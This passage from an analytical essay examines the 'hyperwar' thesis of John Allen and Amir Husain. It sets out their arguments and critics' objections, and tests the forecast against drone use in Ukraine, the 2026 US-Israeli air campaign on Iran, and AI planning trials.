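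Work explains the plan in detail in *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, a chapter in a different book, *AI at War*. The chapter shows his thinking but not what he wrote in *Hyperwar*. The Pentagon would put AI systems with narrow tasks, under human supervision, into every part of its battle networks. Sensors would recognise objects instead of sending raw data to a processing centre. AI would also help analysts find patterns, propose plans to commanders, and let weapons coordinate their attacks. The whole force would then act faster than its opponent. Mistakes by the machines would be acceptable as long as their decisions were faster than people's and no worse.

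Work expected this to change the force structure, meaning the number and kinds of people, units and equipment. An active-duty service member costs well over $100,000 on average, and personnel costs rise faster than inflation. Guided weapons will make battles between great powers extremely deadly, and unmanned systems keep improving. He therefore expected the share of machines to grow until war became largely robotic.

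Work differs from Allen and Husain on the role of people and on timing. In an undated piece on great-power war, he treats "hyper war" as another name for his own "algorithmic warfare", but he places it 20 to 25 years in the future and expects people to use machines to make better decisions and to control large numbers of them. At the CNAS briefing he predicted that democracies would try to keep humans in or on the loop, while authoritarian states might not. He pointed out that Soviet planners had wanted to automate their targeting and strike system completely. If Work, Allen and Husain are all correct, democracies will have chosen to fight at a disadvantage.

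Work's statement for the launch of *Hyperwar* was more about people than machines. He called for "thoughtful conversations" on recruitment, training, education, force design, operations and ethics, but did not propose a doctrine to cover them. He said the results of these conversations would determine whether the United States could keep its technological dominance.

### A defence secretary at machine speed

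Anderson and Cole tried to supply some of the answers in an essay that the U.S. Naval Institute published in June 2019. It opens with a story set on the eighteenth day of a war in the Pacific. The US defence secretary is crossing Pennsylvania in an armoured bus because she must keep moving to reduce the risk of cyber and electronic attack. She has just slept for the first time in three days. The president has told her to proceed with an operation and inform Congress afterwards.

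The essay then describes how her job would change. Staffs would shrink, and commanders in the field might report straight to her, bypassing layers of the bureaucracy. Her deputy would develop new ways of fighting and keep officials from stalling hurried modernisation. She would need secure communications wherever she went, perhaps including a direct link to her brain. Recruits would train individually in virtual reality. Anderson and Cole nevertheless think finding recruits who can decide and act under such pressure may matter more than any investment in machines, and warn leaders not to neglect integrity and moral courage in a crisis.

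The end of the story undercuts this emphasis on character. The secretary secretly mutes her data helmet for much of the day and fills its display with alpine meadows. She thinks there is too much data for a person to decide both well and quickly, so she lets the battle-management software work. Anderson and Cole present this as her way of coping and contrast her with a president who takes in everything and cannot decide. But if she has stopped following the data, it is hard to see what her judgement adds when she approves the software's plan. The layers removed for speed also included people who might have noticed a mistake.

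Cole warned on AFCEA's panel in February 2018 that the speed of machine decisions would "eclipse the political and civilian ability". A month later, in Defense One's *Putin Says Russia's New Weapons Can't Be Beat* (2018), he and Husain nevertheless urged the United States to embrace AI and robotics faster, "uncomfortably so", and suggested that swarms of drones launched from submarines could stop Russian missiles.

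### Adopt or fall behind

Allen and Husain's August essay contains the same tension. They expect autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, because the weapons will be more precise and commanders will be more willing to lose them. They also fear that leaders will find wars easier to justify when the losses are machines. They still advise investing more in research and development to seek a tenfold advantage over rivals.

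The fear has a precedent. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not need congressional approval under the War Powers Resolution, partly because American forces faced little danger. Autonomous weapons would let administrations make that argument more often.

The case for speed begins with the fact that other countries don't have to follow American restraint. Husain told the CNAS briefing that after 2001 the United States had refused to sell armed drones to about half a dozen countries, all of which then acquired Chinese ones. China gained customers and, he argued, access to data from several war zones. In 2021 Allen acknowledged a moral dilemma about autonomous weapons but argued that rivals were already investing heavily in them. According to a summary of Allen and Husain's talk, he said that if the United States lagged behind, it would decide and adapt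 more slowly, hit targets less accurately and be easier to surprise. Falling behind might also invite an attack.

Some of the evidence for urgency was poor. Husain told reporters that China was spending $150 billion a year on AI, against $1.2 billion or $1.3 billion by the US government. The Chinese figure seems to be Beijing's 2017 target for the size of the country's whole AI industry by 2030, which is not a government budget. Robert Work argued more carefully that AI is too widely available for anyone to build a two-decade lead, and he urged Americans to assume that the race was even.

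If no lead lasts, speed gives less of an advantage than Allen and Husain suggest. A military can be the first to acquire a technology and still lose its lead to one that reorganises around it. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for their battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook them by using carriers as floating airfields.

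Scharre raises a more basic objection to fighting at machine speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he asked how anyone would control escalation or end a war when the fighting is too fast for people, and said there were no good answers. An American lead would not solve this problem, and it would get worse if a rival caught up.

A simple game, also not from the book, shows where the two sides disagree. Two rivals each decide whether to rush automation. If both hold back, each scores 2. If only one rushes, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. If both rush, neither gains an advantage and war is easier to start, so each scores 1. Rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both finish with 1 instead of 2. Now suppose hurried systems are so unreliable that rushing alone scores only 1. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, and an agreement to do so could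 last if each side could check on the other.

The case for moving quickly therefore depends on whether hastily built systems work in battle and whether rivals can verify each other's restraint. Verification would be hard, because a supervised drone may differ from an autonomous one only by a software setting. That difficulty supports Allen and Husain's argument for investment, but it does not explain why they propose nothing to make wars harder to start. The United States could automate its ships' missile defences quickly and still require Congress to approve any attack by autonomous weapons, even one that puts no American at risk.

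## How was the book received, and have later wars borne it out?

Reviewers almost entirely ignored the book, but journalists, officers and think tanks began using the word "hyperwar". Recent wars bear out part of the forecast, since AI now helps militaries find targets and draft plans much faster than before. In the best-documented cases, however, people still approve the attacks, and speed has not reliably won wars.

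### The book

SparkCognition's launch announcement included two endorsements, neither of them an independent review. Victoria Nuland, a former US ambassador, called the book a "must read" for people who want to stay "in the loop or on the loop". She was then chief executive of CNAS, where three of the contributors held posts. Michael Horowitz, who had co-written a CNAS report with Scharre that July, praised the book's "new and interesting insights". Nuland apparently valued the book as a guide to keeping control of the machines. Allen's own statement in the announcement emphasized speed instead. He said it would decide who dominated a battle and that the United States could not risk falling behind.

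Iriarte (2018), *AI in warfare book released*, a notice in the trade magazine *Military Embedded Systems*, repeated the company's summary, Allen's statement and the list of contributors without offering an opinion. *Force* published an extract for Indian readers, also without assessing the book. No newspaper or scholarly journal is known to have reviewed it.

Writers who discuss hyperwar tend to cite the authors' articles rather than the book. The American Security Project quotes the 2017 essay. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023), a long critique of AI in command, cites Husain's 2021 article but not the book. This may be because the articles made the same case in fewer pages.

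### The word

Journalists were using "hyperwar" before the book came out. In a 2018 news article quoted by the blog Copyriot, Barnes and Chin explained it as war too fast for "unassisted humans". This is a weaker claim than the 2017 definition, because an officer with good software might still keep up. Barnes and Chin also reported that Allen wanted NATO to set up a centre to study hyperwar.

Allen also received more credit for the word "hyperwar" than he and Husain had claimed. GLOBSEC introduced him at its 2023 forum as "one of the originators" of the term. World of DaaS credited him with co-inventing it in the notes to its podcast interview *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan’s future* (2026).

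Allen made his boldest claim about speed at the Defense Department seminar in December 2021. According to the summary of Allen and Husain's talk, he expected fast American decisions to leave opponents no time to make their own and so cause their "moral collapse", presumably meaning they would lose the will to fight. Husain added that advanced software had already spread widely, which would leave few opponents slow enough for that to happen.

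Husain later wrote in *Hyperwar Ascendant*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that militaries everywhere seemed to accept hyperwar "as a de facto reality". He said he and Allen first worked on the idea in 2015, a year before Allen joined Husain's board.

Scharre, a contributor to the book, treats the same prospect as a danger. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) he compares hyperwar to the battlefield "singularity" described by Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Command College, a point at which humans can no longer follow the fighting and must leave most decisions to machines. Scharre accepts much of the reasoning about how AI would change combat. He writes that an infantry squad has roughly seven to fourteen soldiers because people cannot coordinate many more, whereas AI could coordinate thousands of units. But he worries that nobody could control or end a war fought this way.

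He also expects it much later than Allen and Husain do. *Four Battlegrounds* puts swarming across a whole battlefield decades away, if it ever comes. In his interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he still spoke of "the next several decades".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes a similar argument without using the word "hyperwar", and adds that automatic retaliation could turn an accident into a war. One example is MonsterMind, a US cyber-defence programme that might eventually have launched counterattacks without human involvement.

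### Objections to the thesis

Few scholars answer Allen and Husain by name. Hunter and Bowen, who do cite Husain, raise the most fundamental objection. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases. The two argue that command requires abduction, which means finding the best explanation for the facts at hand, even when they fit no familiar pattern. If enemy tanks leave a bridge they have held for weeks, they may be retreating, short of fuel or setting a trap. Records of similar moves are of limited help, because this enemy may be breaking the pattern on purpose. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data and computing power cannot make AI fit for tactical or strategic command.

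That conclusion looks weaker now, because language models can propose explanations as well as recognise patterns. Even Anthony King, a prominent sceptic, accepts that they can generate hypotheses, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of his *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). The objection applies mainly to strategic decisions and was never strong against well-defined tasks such as the destroyer's defence.

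King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, bases his own case on how militaries have used AI. He examined Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, along with Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems and several systems in Ukraine. He found that in all of them AI helped people decide but did not replace them. He expects this to continue because war serves political ends. As StrategyPage's *Book Review* explains, a commander has to judge the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors.

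But King looks only about five years ahead, so his findings cannot rule out a longer forecast. They also fit the gradual path from advice to delegation that Allen and Husain hinted at. To refute Allen and Husain, a critic would have to show that commanders can keep the final decision without losing to an enemy that delegates it to AI.

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that in wars after 2030, any country that keeps humans in or on the loop "will lose". His claim depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. Allen and Husain set no such condition, and the destroyer that succeeds in their scenario fights in 2027.

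In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) draw on economics to argue that as AI makes prediction easier, the good data and clear judgement it depends on become more valuable. Both may be scarce in war. A program can estimate where a convoy will be in an hour, but someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to a nearby village. Hunter and Bowen note that Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt an often-cited piece of evidence for AI pilots, the simulated dogfight of 2020 in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot. The program had adapted so closely to complicated opponents that it responded wrongly to a simpler threat.

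James Johnson goes further in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, arguing that AI cannot reliably or safely even help commanders judge a strategic situation.

Husain and Allen leave people to provide "broad, high-level inputs". More recently, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) objected in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders learn to grasp a whole situation quickly only by practising. Officers who always defer to software get less practice, so their high-level inputs may get worse. Lacey wants to automate battle, but he agrees that officers will need the deepest possible understanding of war.

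Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the same habit of deferring to machines, known as automation bias. Where officers defer this way, machines already make the decisions. This partly supports Allen and Husain's forecast, but not their optimism.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has made drones central to modern war, but people fly most of them. UnHerd reports that most combat there is fought through drone operators' goggles, which show the view from the aircraft's camera. Steering one drone all the way to its target is very different from launching a swarm with a sweep of the hand, as the captain does.

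Autonomy has succeeded most clearly in terminal guidance, which ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* describes as the model example. Software recognises the target and steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. This bears out Husain and Allen's claim that onboard software makes drones harder to jam. A person no longer controls the final seconds of flight but may still choose the target.

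AI has also helped Ukrainian commanders combine Russian phone records, radio signals, and satellite and radar images into a single picture. This use fits the broader 2018 account of hyperwar, in which much of the speed comes from decision support.

There is less evidence for perfect coordination. Scharre writes that most groups of drones in combat are not true swarms, because the drones do not respond to each other's actions. Israel allegedly used the first true swarm in Gaza in June 2021.

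Drones and sensors also make it harder to win in the way Husain and Allen proposed, by quickly gathering a small force against an isolated part of a larger one. The troops are detected as they gather. During the battle of Bakhmut, from July 2022 to May 2023, even small units could move only after their side had destroyed the enemy's surveillance, usually in a long fight. Individual strikes can get faster, but King concludes, according to StrategyPage, that AI has produced slow wars of attrition instead of rapid manoeuvre.

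Bakhmut is an early case, and Allen and Husain could reply that its drones had little autonomy and that machines can gather in places where soldiers cannot. According to Lacey, Ukraine now wants AI to run as much of its war as possible. In his interview on Summation with Auren Hoffman on 17 March 2026, Allen discussed why the war was advancing autonomous weapons faster than, in the words of the show's notes, "any defense department predicted". The notes do not give his reasons. The use of terminal guidance supports his view of how quickly autonomous weapons are being adopted.

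King disagrees with Husain and Allen about logistics. He argues that autonomous machines need a great deal of support, which only a large and experienced human organisation can provide. Ukraine uses ground drones to supplement its supply system, and they can relieve soldiers of some dangerous work there, but they do not make the system unnecessary.

### The air war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, call the conflict America's first full-scale AI war, though key details remain secret, including which decisions the military automated. The main known system was the Maven Smart System, which combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data to help staff find and choose targets.

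The campaign supports the claim about speed, at least if speed means the number of decisions. Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, brought another tenfold increase. If the two gains multiply, targeting became fifty times faster. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, compares the pace of the opening weeks, about 500 targets a day, with the military's goal of 1,000 an hour. Spread evenly over the day, the figures work out as follows:

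| Pace | Per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 1,000 targets | 3.6 seconds |
| Opening weeks | about 21 targets | just under 3 minutes |
| The 38 days as a whole | about 14 strikes | just over 4 minutes |

Arquilla treats these intervals as the time available to consider each target, which would be right only if one team handled every target in turn. If fifty teams had split the 500 daily targets and worked around the clock, each team could have spent 2.4 hours on each of its targets. The figures measure the whole system's output, but not how long anyone considered a strike.

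People remained in the loop, so the war did not meet the strict definition of hyperwar. They did not prevent a strike on the first day that killed 150 people, 120 of them children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, which stood next to a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Arquilla says the targeting data dated from before the school opened a decade earlier, and that nobody checked it against the latest satellite images. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says operators did validate the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, and blames poor intelligence and the confusion of war.

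On Arquilla's account, human approval had become a formality, whereas according to Global Security Review it was a real check that failed, and slowing down would have helped only if it had produced better information. Both accounts count against the idea that faster targeting alone will make war more precise.

The pressure to hurry came from inside the US military, whereas Allen and Husain had predicted it would come from a fast enemy. Arquilla blames the US Air Force's "obsession" with high tempo. Something similar may have happened in Gaza, where, according to reports that Lacey cites, Lavender found targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. That is close to machine speed, even though the people on Lavender's lists were not making decisions that fast.

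Arquilla concludes that strategic air power in the Iran campaign, "even AI-aided, failed yet again". This counts against Allen's 2021 prediction, since the attacker had a huge advantage in targeting and, on Arquilla's account, still failed. But "yet again" suggests that bombing also failed before AI, so this failure is limited evidence about AI. If bombing usually fails to achieve its political aims, software that finds more targets won't necessarily change that. Lacey is impressed by the number of strikes in the same campaign. Allen and Husain can claim support from the number of targets hit, but not from the outcome of the war.

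### Planning trials and a new command

The best evidence that software can do a commander's planning is a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, reported in *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026). An AI system and human planners each drew up courses of action for the same kind of operational problem. The AI took less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes. Within limits such as fuel and available forces, 97 percent of the AI's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans.

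This supports the claim that software can plan faster than people, and perhaps better. However, the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand. If that took an hour before every plan, the AI would have been slower overall, but it would hardly matter if done once for hundreds of plans. The trial lasted only two weeks, and it does not support removing people, since one operator called the AI's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

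The Pentagon has begun using such tools. Its Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously searches intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people choose the targets. Richards and Arrington expect AI to allow smaller headquarters that are easier to disperse and hide, which would be part of the change in force structure that Work called for. They warn that a small staff may not cope when it loses its network or a key officer, because spare people keep a headquarters working in a crisis.

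By October 2026 the Pentagon had also created an Autonomous Warfare Command. David Petraeus, a retired general who led US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, praised it but called for faster change, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*. The new command fits Husain's view that the military must reorganise as well as buy new technology. It is evidence of what the Pentagon expects from autonomous weapons, but we can learn little from it about whether they will give the United States an advantage in battle.
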